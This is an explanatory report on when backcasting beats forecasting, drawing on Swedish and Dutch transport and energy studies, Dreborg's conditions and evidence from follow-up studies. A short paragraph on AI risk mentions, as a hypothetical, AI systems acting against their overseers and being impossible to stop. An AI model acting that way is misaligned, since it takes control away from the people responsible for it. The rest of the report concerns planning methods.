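# When backcasting is a better method than forecasting, and whether AI meets the conditions

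## What backcasting and forecasting each do

In backcasting, planners describe a future that meets a goal they have chosen, then work back to the present to find out whether and how anyone could reach it. Forecasters use present conditions, trends and judgment to estimate what is likely to happen. Energy researchers developed backcasting in the 1970s, and planners have since used it mostly for environmental problems that will take decades to solve. Its advocates recommend it only for some problems, and have named conditions under which it should come before forecasting. They did not have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, and the question is whether AI meets those conditions.

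### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts studies of the future by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target.

Forecasting predicts what will happen. *Transport systems meeting climate targets* (Åkerman, 2011) gives weather forecasts and predictions of a city's traffic as examples, and also includes "what-if" studies, such as estimating what a congestion charge would do in Stockholm. Forecasts work best where laws of nature govern the outcome. According to *Backcasting and Sustainable transport scenarios for 2050* (2015), a set of lecture slides from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, their usefulness in the social sciences varies a lot, and they work poorly over long horizons and when trends break.

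Planners use exploratory scenarios, a set of different possible futures, to study what can happen. They test whether a strategy would work in each future, and usually can't control which one occurs. Åkerman gives the example of house insurance. By far the most likely outcome is that a house suffers no major damage, so an owner guided only by a forecast would not insure it, but nearly all owners do. The oil company Shell made the technique popular in business. Before the 1973 oil crisis, its planners had worked through how consumers and countries might react to a shortage.

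Börjeson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scenario for reaching a target. Planners can use a "preserving" scenario if marginal adjustments within present structures are enough. If the structures themselves have to change, they need a "transforming" scenario, which they typically build by backcasting.

Forecasting, exploratory scenarios and adaptive planning are the forward methods, which start from the present. In adaptive planning, planners choose first steps that keep options open and decide in advance which signs will trigger a change of course. Planners can combine forward methods with backcasting. For example, Kok and colleagues (2011) had stakeholders write four exploratory scenarios for European water policy and then work backwards within each one.

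### Where backcasting came from

John Robinson, the Canadian researcher who named backcasting, said it is distinguished by its concern with "how desirable (energy) futures can be attained" rather than which futures are likely. The analyst works back from a chosen future to determine whether it is physically feasible and what policies would be needed to reach it. Quist (2007) notes in *Backcasting for a sustainable future* that analysts can also work back from a future nobody wants and ask what would have prevented it. Another variant, backcasting from principles, uses a list of conditions that any acceptable future must meet instead of a detailed picture of one future.

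In the mid-1970s, official forecasts showed energy demand rising without end. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins proposed an alternative, "backwards-looking analysis", and Swedish researchers were doing similar work in response to the oil crisis. Robinson renamed and developed Lovins's approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982). It resembled the "normative forecasting" of the 1960s, which set goals for technology and took the Apollo space programme as a model. After the Brundtland Report of 1987 made sustainable development a common aim of governments, researchers applied backcasting to transport, cities, water and farming, and from the early 1990s they began to involve citizens and interest groups. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, counted 753 papers on it between 1973 and 2022. They also warn that the term has no standard meaning. Saglietti, Holmén and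 Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, found that people use it for a general approach, a method, and a single step within a method.

### Robinson's seven steps in a Swedish study

The most widely copied backcasting procedure comes from Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990), which proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) summarises it in seven steps. A 2007 study by Jonas Åkerman and three co-authors for the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency shows what each step involves. They used a four-step version, but their material fits Robinson's outline well enough.

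1. Determine the objectives: the purpose, the scope in time and space, and the number of scenarios. The problem was climate change, and the study covered all energy use and energy supply in Sweden up to 2050. The researchers wrote five scenarios, which they called images of the future.

2. Specify goals, constraints and targets, in numbers where possible. The goal was to keep global warming below two degrees. The researchers judged that this required a cut of at least 70 percent in world emissions, while world population grew from 6.5 to 9 billion. Thirty percent of the old total, shared among 9 billion people, leaves each person about 22 percent of the 2005 level. They then assumed equal energy use per person across the world. For Swedes, who started above the world average, that meant going from 8.5 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person to 1.15, a cut of more than 85 percent.

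3. Describe the present system. AirClim, in *Sustainable Energy Scenarios in Sweden* (2009), gives the starting point: in 2005 Sweden used 460 terawatt-hours of energy, less than one of them from wind, and emitted 78 million tonnes of greenhouse gases if one counts international transport. Some of the movement was in the wrong direction. According to KTH's slides, air travel was growing by about 5 percent a year while fuel use per passenger-kilometre fell by only 2 percent. At this point the Swedish researchers added a check on whether moderate adjustments to the trends would be enough.

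4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning the things the planner cannot control. The important one was how much bioenergy the world would have. The researchers took a high value of 80 petawatt-hours a year and a low one of 25.

5. Carry out the scenario analysis. The team crossed the two bioenergy supplies with three ways of life: high material consumption, more consumption of services, and more leisure with less consumption. That makes six combinations, and they left out plentiful bioenergy with more leisure because it was the easiest to achieve. Each of the other five reaches 1.15 tonnes. In all of them energy use falls to about half, and wind and wave power together supply 30 to 45 terawatt-hours, with the higher figure where biomass is scarce.

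6. Determine what implementation requires, both in policy and in behaviour. KTH's slides list a carbon tax that also covers aviation fuel, congestion charges, taxes per kilometre on trucks, denser cities and new railways.

7. Analyse the social, economic and environmental impacts, compare the results with the targets, and go back to earlier steps where they do not fit. In Stockholm much of this happens during the drafting. As Åkerman describes the practice, researchers show draft images to a reference group (here from industry, national authorities and universities) and revise them to serve other social aims as well, so long as the main target still holds.

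Practitioners disagree about step 6. Geurs and van Wee think Robinson's outline neglects timing. They want a dated path from the present to the target year, because renewing a fleet of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes 15 to 30 years or more and infrastructure needs planning well before construction. Åkerman sees little point in a detailed path over several decades, since the future will bring surprises, but makes an exception for roads, railways and buildings, because present decisions largely settle what will stand in 2050. The disagreement is therefore smaller for infrastructure, which Geurs and van Wee also want planned early.

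### What a forecast would have delivered

*How much transport can the climate stand?* (Åkerman and Höjer, 2006), an earlier study with a somewhat looser climate target, contains a direct comparison for the transport part of the system. Åkerman and Höjer first worked out how much energy Swedish transport could use in 2050. They estimated a sustainable world supply of 125 petawatt-hours, or 13.9 megawatt-hours for each of 9 billion people, and gave a third of that to transport. The target was therefore 4.6 megawatt-hours per person, compared with 12.5 in 2000.

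Åkerman and Höjer then projected the trends to 2050. They took the official Swedish transport forecast, which ran to 2020, assumed that air travel would grow by 5 percent a year until then, and halved all growth rates for the following thirty years. On those assumptions, each Swede travels 33,300 kilometres a year in 2050, twice the distance of 2000, and flies 13,800 kilometres instead of 2,900. They also assumed, optimistically, that the whole technical potential for efficient vehicles would come into use, which roughly halves the energy needed per kilometre, but the doubled distance cancels that gain. According to KTH's slides, the result is 11.7 megawatt-hours per person, about two and a half times the target.

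This is useful to know, and a backcaster needs it too, but the calculation shows only that the trend misses the target. It doesn't describe a transport system that would meet the target, as Åkerman and Höjer's image of 2050 does. In their image, total travel per person stays close to its level in 2000, leisure travel rises by a third, and car travel in cities falls by half as people live closer to what they need and do more by video link. They concluded that cities would often need almost no new main roads, even with a considerably larger population. A road planner who accepted the forecast, with its growth in local car travel, would have had reason to build new ones.

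### Dreborg's contrast

The Swedish futures researcher Karl Henrik Dreborg compared backcasting and forecasting in 1996. The comparison below is Geurs and van Wee's adapted version, in slightly plainer words.

| | Forecasting | Backcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical view | Context of justification; causes determine outcomes | Context of discovery; causes and human intentions both matter |
| Perspective | Dominant trends, likely futures, marginal adjustments, how to adapt to trends | A social problem that needs solving, desirable futures, scope for human choice, strategic decisions, freedom of action |
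| Approach | Extend trends into the future, then test how sensitive the result is | Define interesting futures, then analyse their consequences and the conditions for reaching them |
| Techniques | Econometric models, mathematical algorithms | Partial and conditional extrapolation, normative and system dynamics models, expert judgment, Delphi surveys (repeated rounds of expert questionnaires) |

A dominant trend is a development strong enough that forecasters normally assume it will continue. A forecast is useful to someone who has to adapt to such a trend, but it mainly describes the problem for someone who wants to end it. Likelihood is also a poor guide to what is physically possible. AirClim recalls that between 1939 and 1942, when the war cut Sweden off from most supplies, the country reduced its oil consumption by 93 percent and its coal consumption by half without major disruption.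 Nobody would have predicted those figures by extending the trends of 1938. Sweden made the reductions out of necessity, and AirClim grants that they could not happen in the same way today.

Geurs and van Wee place the merits of backcasting largely in discovery rather than justification. In the philosophy of science, discovery means coming up with an idea, and justification means showing that it is valid. A forecast is judged by whether it comes true, but a backcast of Sweden in 2050 is not a prediction, so a different outcome does not refute it. Its value lies in the options it brings to light. Judging it by its accuracy would therefore be unfair, but without that test it is hard to say when a backcast has failed.

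The table separates the two methods more cleanly than researchers do in practice. Åkerman's backcasts include population forecasts, and the trend calculation for Swedish transport is itself a forecast. The methods differ more in the questions researchers use them to answer than in their tools.

### Roadmaps, targets and another use of the word

Roadmapping is closely related to backcasting. A roadmap charts the steps, often technical ones, that lead to a goal over time, and the people who draw one have usually accepted the goal already. Backcasting must first establish what a future that meets the goal would look like and whether it is feasible. Each method can be used within the other. Kishita and colleagues list roadmapping among the tools that help a backcaster develop pathways, while IDOS (2008), a German development research institute, gives an example of backcasting inside a roadmapping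 process.

Backcasting requires more than setting a goal. The Dutch government wanted carbon dioxide emissions from road traffic to stop growing by 2000 and to be 10 percent below their 1986 level by 2010. Geurs and van Wee report that emissions from vehicles and other mobile sources instead rose by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2000, and that the fiscal measures meant to curb car use had been too limited to have much effect. In a backcast, analysts start from a target like this and work out what the transport system would have to look like, which measures would produce it, and when those measures would have to begin, but the backcast does not ensure that anyone carries them out.

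Statisticians and climate scientists use "backcasting" to mean estimating unknown past values, such as temperatures from before anyone kept records, from later, better-known ones. This meaning is unrelated to the one in this report and doesn't involve a goal.

### The three problems in "AI risk"

AI risk covers three separate problems. The first is loss of control, where AI systems might act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who might be unable to stop them. The second is harmful use, where a system does what its user asks and the user means harm, as in a cyberattack. The third is harm to livelihoods and to the distribution of power, which can happen without a malfunction or a malicious user. A company in perfect control of its systems could still put many people out of work, or gain more power than any government can check. A future that solves one of these problems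 may not solve the others, and a condition that favours backcasting may hold for only some of them.

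## The conditions under which scholars prefer backcasting

Dreborg's comparison of the two methods comes from his 1996 article *Essence of Backcasting*. In the same article he described the kind of problem for which he thought backcasting particularly useful, and later writers on the method have often repeated the description. It has five parts:

1. The problem is complex, and affects many sectors and levels of society.
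2. It calls for major change. Marginal change will not solve it.
3. Dominant trends are part of the problem.
4. Externalities play a large part in it. These are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are missing from its price, so the market does not deal with them satisfactorily.
5. The time horizon is long enough to leave room for deliberate choice.

Dreborg thought that sustainability problems have all of these characteristics.

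People who repeat the list tend to shorten it. *Backcasting* (Holmberg and Robert, 2000) gives only two of the conditions, that the problem is complex and that present trends are part of it. *Backcasting a roadmap to transformational change*, a Sustainable Brands guide for companies, gives four and omits the long horizon. *GIS-based Backcasting* (Haslauer, Blaschke and Biberacher) also gives four, but it omits the need for major change and mistakenly turns externalities into "external factors". An external factor is something the planner cannot control, like the world's supply of bioenergy in the Swedish energy study. The case for backcasting is weaker the more a problem depends on such factors, so the mistake nearly reverses the advice.

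### What a forecaster would get wrong

Forecasters usually model one part of society and take the rest as given. This works over a few years, because the rest changes little, but it fails for complex problems over longer periods. Dreborg's *Images of Future Transport in Europe* presents three futures for 2020 from POSSUM, a study for the European Commission, and telework has different effects in two of them. In one, governments have limited urban sprawl, and many suburban centres have well-equipped offices where people can work near home. Total travel is about the same as in 1995. In the other, telework also replaces many commuter trips, but people have moved further out, and the longer distances cancel much of the benefit. A forecaster who estimated the effect of telework but assumed that people would live in the same places would get neither result.

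Forecasting is also less dependable when major change is needed. Forecasting models rely on relationships measured in the past, such as how much more people drive when petrol gets cheaper, and these hold only as long as the conditions behind them do. Kishita and colleagues point out that prediction requires some stability in the system under study. A planner who intends to change the system can't count on that stability. KTH's lecture slides describe forecasts as a way to make slight, short-term adjustments to a strategy.

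Where a dominant trend is part of the problem, acting on a forecast can make things worse. For example, when officials build roads for the traffic they expect, the roads make driving easier and help bring that traffic about. The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson warned in 2000 that forecasts risk bringing about the problems that current trends would cause. Dreborg thought that people's sense of what is possible or reasonable can be a major obstacle to change, and a trend forecast does not widen it.

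Externalities help explain why a harmful trend doesn't correct itself. According to KTH, air travel by Swedes caused 8.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2006, 11 percent of the Swedish total, and Swedes flew six times as much as the average person in the world. Most of the people who will live with the resulting warming were not the passengers. Aviation was also exempt from carbon dioxide tax and value added tax. A forecaster who estimates demand for flights from incomes and ticket prices is using prices that leave out the damage, and the forecast doesn't reveal the omission.

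Externalities are the weakest of the five reasons to choose backcasting over forecasting. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage an externality causes, and an ordinary "what-if" forecast can estimate what that tax would do. The condition is a stronger reason for backcasting when any tax governments would accept is far below the damage, or when the harm crosses so many borders that each country can leave the effort to the others.

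The long horizon matters because more can be changed over it. Next year's traffic depends on roads, houses and workplaces that already exist, so a forecast of it may be quite good and there is little to decide. Over thirty years much of this can change, but the measures that would change it have long lead times, meaning that they take effect long after they are decided on. Neuvonen, in *Re-focusing on the Future*, recalls drawing a timeline from 2010 to 2050 for a planning competition in the Helsinki region. Forty years felt long at first, but projects due for completion in the 2030s and 2040s turned out to need decisions in the 2010s or early 2020s. A new railway, for example, is unlikely to get from first plans to opening in less than a decade. A forecast doesn't include such deadlines because it has no goal to meet.

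Scholars don't agree on how long the horizon should be. It is typically 40 to 50 years according to KTH's slides, but Kishita and colleagues also allow for studies of 10 to 20 years, which they call short-term. Geurs and van Wee set the target year of their Dutch transport study at 2030. They say that the analysis would also hold for 2040 or 2050, but not for a date much before 2030, because the measures could not take effect in time. Whether a horizon is long enough therefore depends on the lead times rather than on a fixed number of years, and ten years is plenty for a problem whose remedies take two.

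### Goal analysis

Planners can test, at least roughly, whether a problem needs major change. Mattias Höjer and colleagues in Stockholm do this in the second of their four steps, after setting the goal and before developing images of the future. In this step, called goal analysis, they judge whether the goal seems reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough and there is no reason to backcast, and KTH's diagram of the method leads back to forecasts. Otherwise, planners go on to develop the images.

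The researcher needs a goal, a projection of present trends, and an estimate of how much moderate policies and better technology could improve on those trends. The estimate should be generous, so that if it still falls short of the goal, the researcher has good reason to think these measures are not enough.

Aviation makes a simple example. On KTH's figures of 5 percent annual growth in air travel and a 2 percent annual fall in fuel use per passenger-kilometre, and if each litre of fuel does the same damage as before, emissions change every year by a factor of

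1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029

which is growth of 2.9 percent a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.029, or about 24 years. Between 2005 and 2050 emissions would grow to 3.6 times their starting level. Over the same period, the Swedish energy study needed average emissions per person to fall to less than a seventh.

Better engineering would not close a gap of this size. With travel growing at 5 percent a year, emissions would rise by 0.8 percent a year even if fuel use per passenger-kilometre fell by 4 percent a year instead of 2. Fuel use per passenger-kilometre would have to fall by nearly 4.8 percent a year to hold emissions level, and by about 9 percent a year for 45 years to cut aviation's emissions by the same proportion as the Swedish average.

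Cleaner fuel would offset the growth of air travel only temporarily. KTH estimates that biofuels could replace about a third of the fossil fuels used for transport. If they replaced a third of aviation's fossil fuel and caused no emissions, growth in air travel of 2.9 percent a year would cancel the saving in about 14 years. Aircraft also affect the climate through the nitrogen oxides and water vapour they emit at high altitude, which a change of fuel may not remove. Marginal improvements are therefore not enough, and the growth of air travel itself has to change. In KTH's scenario for 2050, video meetings have replaced much business flying, leisure flights are back at their 2000 level, and night trains run from Stockholm to Berlin and Brussels.

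Goal analysis often shows that transport will miss its targets. Åkerman and Höjer's trend projection for 2050 missed its target by a wide margin. The POSSUM researchers wanted to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent by 2020, and they found considerable potential in better vehicles and fuels. But these improvements weren't enough to meet their environmental targets, even with cautious estimates of traffic growth.

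The decision to backcast relies on a forecast, and forecasts are supposed to be unreliable in such cases. This matters little for aviation because projected emissions are so far from the target. Even if growth in air travel had dropped to 2.5 percent a year, emissions would still have risen by almost half a percent annually. If projected emissions were close to the target, the decision would depend on growth rates that nobody knows. It also depends on what counts as marginal, which researchers have to judge. A small tax on jet fuel is clearly marginal, but a tax high enough to end cheap holidays abroad may not be. An unexpected invention can bring a target within reach, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis when technology moves quickly.

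### When other methods fit better

Other conditions favour forecasting. Geurs and van Wee report that the OECD, in a 2002 publication from its large backcasting project on transport, found forecasting appealing where setting goals may be controversial, where nobody knows the desired goals, or where people consider them unattainable. It also suits evaluating measures that are already politically acceptable. Forecasting tends to lead to small steps, which people see as a responsible response to present realities.

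These points explain why policymakers like forecasting, but they don't show that it gives better answers. An unknown goal is a real obstacle to backcasting, because a backcast starts from a goal. Controversy about the goal is a smaller obstacle, because planners can write a separate image of the future for each view and compare what the images would require. A government may still prefer to avoid the argument.

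Believing that a goal is unattainable is a poor reason to reject backcasting, since Robinson proposed the method partly to find out whether a desired future is feasible. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gives officials almost the opposite advice from the OECD's. Its guide *Futures Thinking Backcasting* recommends the method for issues where it is unclear how to reach the desired future, or whether anyone can.

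Exploratory scenarios are more suitable for actors who can't influence which future arrives. KTH's slides give the global economy, social values and the development of technology as examples of what such actors have to accept. Dreborg similarly argues in the POSSUM paper that when actors can greatly affect what happens, it is reasonable for them to try to shape the future, and backcasting helps them do so. When policy can't control essential parts of the system, they need a flexible strategy that can cope with surprise. The same development may be outside one actor's control but within another's. For example, a bus company has to accept the national fuel taxes that a finance ministry sets.

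Policymakers could change much of European transport by 2020, but they couldn't control how willing the world's powers would be to cooperate or how much citizens would care about the environment. The POSSUM researchers therefore began with three scenarios for these outside conditions and looked for a way to meet the same targets in each. Their solution depends mainly on reducing the need for transport in the scenario where citizens are active but there is no global agreement. It depends mainly on cleaner vehicles in the scenario where governments cooperate but people refuse to change their habits. The third scenario has both active citizens and global cooperation, so the researchers balanced the two approaches.

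Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, compare backcasting with decision analysis, a set of methods for making a well-defined choice in the present. Backcasting typically involves many actors, a broad and poorly defined problem and a time horizon of more than thirty years, while decision analysis typically involves one decision-maker, a narrow problem, a horizon of less than five years and marginal solutions. They would use both methods, backcasting to find a direction and decision analysis to choose the first policies, because a distant vision has no effect until someone turns it into present decisions.

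### Whether the conditions are necessary or sufficient

Dreborg did not say that backcasting requires all five conditions, and some are plainly unnecessary. The Apollo programme, for example, started from a chosen goal and worked out how to reach it. It involved enormous changes in technology, but no harmful trend or externality made it necessary, and it reached the Moon in just over eight years.

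The five conditions are also not sufficient. A low-lying island state that rising seas will flood meets all of them. The problem affects every part of its society, calls for major change and comes from dominant trends in world emissions. It is an externality, since the people who burn the fuel mostly live elsewhere, and it will develop over decades. Yet the island's government has almost no influence on world emissions, so a backcast from a world in which the seas stop rising would leave it with very little to do. It would do better to test its sea walls and resettlement plans against several possible sea levels. The same backcast could be very useful to a group of large emitters. Dreborg's conditions describe only the problem, but his POSSUM paper also considers the planner.

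Two of the conditions, complexity and a long horizon, are good reasons to distrust a simple forecast, but they support exploratory scenarios as much as backcasting. Kok and colleagues consider scenarios in general a key method when the problem is complex, uncertainty is high and a long-term view is essential.

The last possibility is to treat the conditions as reasons that add up, so that a problem that meets five of them makes a stronger case for backcasting than one that meets three. This is probably closest to what Dreborg meant. But the conditions are not independent. An externality allows a harmful trend to continue, a trend that has continued long enough is hard to stop by marginal change, and major change takes a long time. Air travel meets several of the conditions largely for one reason, so simply counting them would exaggerate the case.

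The need for major change and the harmful trend are the most important conditions. When both hold, present developments lead away from the goal and small corrections won't bring them back, so it may help to start from the goal. Externalities are mainly a sign that the trend is unlikely to correct itself. Complexity affects how wide the study has to be, and the time horizon determines whether there is time to act on the results.

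Dreborg's list also has no condition about unpredictability. Neuvonen uses a scheme by Minkkinen and colleagues (2019) that sorts approaches to the future by how much change people pursue and how unpredictable they think the situation is. Conventional planning and prediction suit fairly closed systems with modest uncertainty. Exploratory scenarios and visions of a desired future come in the middle, and a "transformative" approach suits open systems with deep uncertainty. On this scheme, uncertainty alone doesn't rule out working towards a goal. Wilson and colleagues describe uncertainty as the reason for using backcasting, but they think backcasters generally don't address it.

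### What is true by definition

A more basic objection to the second condition, that planners should backcast when they need major change, is that it is true by definition if backcasting is defined as Kishita and colleagues define it. They define backcasting as serving goals that require structural change. They call the work regular planning if the goal is within reach of present structures, even if someone starts from the goal and reasons backwards. A case where this method worked well for a marginal goal therefore couldn't disprove the condition, because it would not count as backcasting.

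The definition of backcasting also affects the condition about trends. Kishita and colleagues describe backcasting as an approach for when current trends do not lead to the transformative goal. The two most important conditions are therefore partly contained in the definition.

They define backcasting narrowly because the word has no standard meaning and a narrow definition makes studies easier to compare. But that definition is a poor basis for arguing about which method works better. If the definition allowed any chosen goal, the advice would become a claim that could be false. Someone could backcast from a marginal goal, such as a 5 percent cut in a city's traffic, and find out whether the exercise was worth the trouble.

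Two factual questions remain under either definition. The first is whether a particular problem needs structural change. Goal analysis can answer that, and for aviation the answer didn't depend on how backcasting is defined. The second is whether people who face such a problem make better decisions by working back from a goal than by using exploratory scenarios or adaptive planning. Settling this would require a comparison of results. Dreborg's reasons are plausible, but they don't include one. They show what forecasters tend to miss, but someone using exploratory scenarios might notice the same things.

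### A checklist

Dreborg took three further conditions for granted. The energy and transport studies from which backcasting came usually met them, so they were easy to overlook.

The first condition is a goal clear enough for people to tell whether a described future meets it. The goal can be a number, such as the Swedish researchers' 1.15 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, but it need not be. Another condition is an actor, such as a government, a company or a group of countries acting together, that can steer toward the goal. How much it can steer depends on what others do. In their Dutch study, Geurs and van Wee assumed that the other OECD countries would meet the same emission targets, and without such an assumption the plan would have looked very different.

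Planners also need to be able to check whether a proposed route to the goal would work. They do not need to know the route at the start, so this condition is largely consistent with the New Zealand advice to use backcasting where the way is unclear. The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) notes that backcasting studies often concern problems like energy policy, where scientists and engineers can determine whether the steps are feasible even if the politics remain uncertain. The Swedish researchers did not know which mix of wind power, biomass and shorter journeys would meet their target, but they could calculate whether a given mix would.

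Backcasting may still be worthwhile if a problem lacks one of Dreborg's five conditions, such as an externality. But if there is no goal, nobody to act or no way to tell what would work, backcasting loses most of its practical use, even if the problem meets all the other conditions. Each condition can also hold only in part, or for one group and not another. A planner would have eight conditions to check for AI risk or any other problem.

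| Condition | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Does the problem involve many sectors and levels of society, so that a remedy in one place has effects in others? | Planning within one sector may be enough |
| Major change | Does goal analysis show that marginal change would miss the goal? | Use ordinary planning |
| Dominant trends | Would the problem persist or get worse if the main trends continued? | Forecast the trends and adapt to them |
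| Externalities | Do the costs fall largely on people outside the transaction, without a price or rule that corrects for them? | Those who cause the harm have their own reasons to reduce it |
| Long horizon | Is there more time left than the necessary measures take to work? | Use whatever measures can work in time |
| A goal that can be stated | Can people say clearly enough what a future must be like to meet the goal? | Use forecasts or exploratory scenarios while working on the goal |
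| An actor able to steer | Can someone, alone or with others, influence which future arrives? | Use exploratory scenarios to prepare for several futures |
| Known ways of reaching the goal | Can anyone check whether the proposed measures would work? | Do research first, and use adaptive planning meanwhile |

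## What evidence there is that backcasting works better

Advocates of backcasting need a measure other than accuracy to show that it works better than forecasting, and four seem reasonable. Planners who backcast might consider a wider range of options, make better decisions over the next few years, or reach their goal more often. The people who take part might also commit more firmly to acting.

All four measures can mislead. A longer list of options may just contain more bad ones, and people can leave a workshop committed to a plan that won't work. Near-term decisions matter most in practice, but it can take decades to learn whether they were right. Reaching the goal depends on oil prices, elections and much else outside the planners' control, and planners can pass this test by choosing an easy goal. A backcast that shows the goal is out of reach also fails the test, although that is useful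 to know.

A fair comparison also has to judge both methods against the same goal. If forecasters were not trying to cut emissions, a rise in emissions does not show that they failed.

### The Dutch transport study

The Dutch part of the OECD's project on environmentally sustainable transport shows what a backcast can add to a forecast of the same system. Geurs and van Wee based their targets on international guidelines on health and the environment rather than on what looked affordable. The targets required Dutch transport to emit 80 percent less carbon dioxide in 2030 than in 1990, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and fine particles. The Kyoto target, by comparison, was a 6 percent cut in about 20 years.

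The first step was a business-as-usual forecast, based on national transport models up to 2015 and extrapolation after that. It projected 75 percent more car traffic in 2030 than in 1990 and three and a half times as many air passengers. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall by a third, but carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 59 percent, to about eight times the target of 20 percent of their 1990 level.

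Geurs and van Wee then looked for a set of measures that would close the gap. They estimated the effect of each measure from expert judgment, earlier research and model simulations, and adjusted the set by trial and error until the totals met the targets. They thought technology alone was very unlikely to be enough, even though they assumed new cars would become 80 percent more fuel-efficient in 30 years, after a gain of about 25 percent in the previous 20.

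In the future they described, technology provides half the carbon dioxide savings, and changes in travel and freight provide the rest. People drive half as far as in the forecast, because they make shorter trips and use trains more. Air travel falls slightly below its 1990 level, and road's share of freight drops from about 60 to 25 percent. Every resident gets a free yearly carbon allowance for travel and can trade parts of it. The allowance covers about 8,000 kilometres in an efficient hybrid car, or 1,400 in a conventional one.

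The researchers also worked out when the measures had to start. They assumed that each measure would have its full effect by 2030, then subtracted the years it takes to win acceptance and prepare a policy and the years the policy then takes to work. The last column of the table is based on their lead times.

| Measure | Preparation | Time to full effect | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use and infrastructure | About 5 years | 15 to 20 years | 2005 to 2010 |
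| Replacing all road vehicles | About 5 years | Up to 15 years | About 2010 |
| Regulations | About 5 years | 1 to 5 years | 2020 to 2024 |

Even these lead times may have been too short. Earlier Dutch policies to cut emissions by technical means, mostly outside transport, had taken about 6 years to prepare and 18 to carry out. A policy that needed 24 years would have had to start in 2006, two years after the article appeared.

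The forecast had shown the size of the problem, but only the backcast gave anyone a reason to change zoning rules in 2005. A planner with a target date and a list of measures and their lead times could work out when to start each one without a backcast, but would first need to know which measures to list. The researchers included land use, which has the longest lead time, because they had found that cleaner vehicles would not be enough.

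Geurs and van Wee concluded that reaching the targets within three decades "does not seem realistic" in the political conditions of the time. They expected timely action only if public opinion changed radically, for example after severe droughts or floods. Cost was a smaller obstacle. They estimated that the plan would leave Dutch national income 4 to 8 percent lower in 2030 than in the forecast, because annual growth would be 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points lower. They also estimated that less pollution, congestion and other damage would make up for 1 to 4 percent.

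The plan, which its own designers thought unrealistic, does badly if judged by goals reached. It does well on the range of options, and it gave ministers a set of deadlines, but the study did not examine whether those deadlines improved any decision. The comparison also favored backcasting, because a business-as-usual forecast doesn't include any attempt to meet the target.

### What became of three Dutch backcasts

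In a 2007 thesis, Quist used interviews and documents to trace what people had done five to ten years after three Dutch backcasts on food and farming. All three backcasts involved companies, researchers, public bodies and interest groups.

One group of participants planned for protein foods that could replace meat. It envisioned these foods replacing 40 percent of meat by 2040, according to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), the Dutch technical university where Quist worked. A research programme grew out of the project, and several companies developed products, with investments of at least several million euros. But some of these companies had not taken part in the programme, so it is hard to tell how much of this the backcast caused.

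The second backcast concerned the countryside around Winterswijk, where participants wanted to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management. It led to a regional programme, and planners in other regions made similar visions. Partly as a result, the provincial government and the water board changed some of their practices.

The third, on sustainable eating at home, led to almost nothing. Its participants produced three visions and a set of proposals, but funders turned the proposals down and the visions faded away.

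Even the two successful projects had produced only niches after all that time, small areas of activity within a food system that otherwise carried on as before. The government provided most of the money, and Quist doubts that much would have happened without it. The Ministry of Agriculture later stopped supporting the work on meat alternatives, partly because it considered the meat sector economically important.

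Quist looked for features that the successful projects shared and the unsuccessful one lacked. The successful projects had support from senior people in the participating organisations, individuals who championed the vision, a single vision instead of three, and participants who contributed money or staff. They also had budgets of around 2 million euros, compared with 200,000 for the other. Giving everyone more influence did not seem to help, since participants had the most say over the content in the project that failed. With only three cases and so many differences, nobody can tell which of them mattered, and Quist does not try to rank them. Quist had also worked on the meat project and carried out the household one, so the thesis is well informed but not independent, though it does report the author's own project as the failure.

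All three projects dealt with sustainability problems of the kind for which Dreborg recommended backcasting, so his conditions cannot explain why only two led to follow-up work. Dreborg offered the conditions as a guide to choosing a method and did not promise success, so this result doesn't refute them. It suggests that money and powerful supporters strongly influence what happens after a backcast. Because Quist had no comparison group of forecasting or scenario projects, the thesis cannot show whether another method would have done as well with the same support.

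Evidence on commitment often has the same gap. *Inner drives* (Köves and Király, 2021) describes a backcast in which a marketing firm brought together all 138 of its staff in 2018 to imagine their industry in 2035. A team of 15 then worked out steps towards the vision and grouped them into eight sets of projects. Most of the projects were still under way when Köves and Király wrote the article, and the managers liked the vision enough to commission a science-fiction novel based on it. The staff also turned towards ecological and social aims that nobody had asked them to discuss, and the researchers wondered whether backcasting itself has this effect. It may, but the team that chose the discussion topics had already talked about sustainability, and one of the two researchers guiding that team was an ecological economist. A day spent on ordinary scenarios, with the same attention from management,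 might have had similar results.

### Little evidence for the alternatives either

Exploratory scenarios have a longer record in business than backcasting, but the evidence for them is not much better. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 studies that assess scenarios of all kinds, with backcasting as one of eight techniques. It concludes that there is "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim. Many of the studies describe single cases or argue from theory, and few compare organisations that used scenarios with those that did not.

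The reviewers found only one study that measured how using scenarios affected organisations' performance. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, companies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This is a correlation, and the higher profits may have led to the use of scenarios, since a profitable company can more easily afford a planning department. They found no study that thoroughly checked whether organisations that had used scenarios later turned out to have more robust strategies.

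There is somewhat more evidence about what people learn. Managers at a Californian water agency, for example, understood climate change better after a series of workshops and changed their views on how to respond. According to the European Environment Agency, people often get these benefits more from taking part than from reading the finished scenarios. That probably applies to backcasting too, and it makes the methods' effects harder to distinguish, because any method that brings the right people together for several days may produce some of the same learning.

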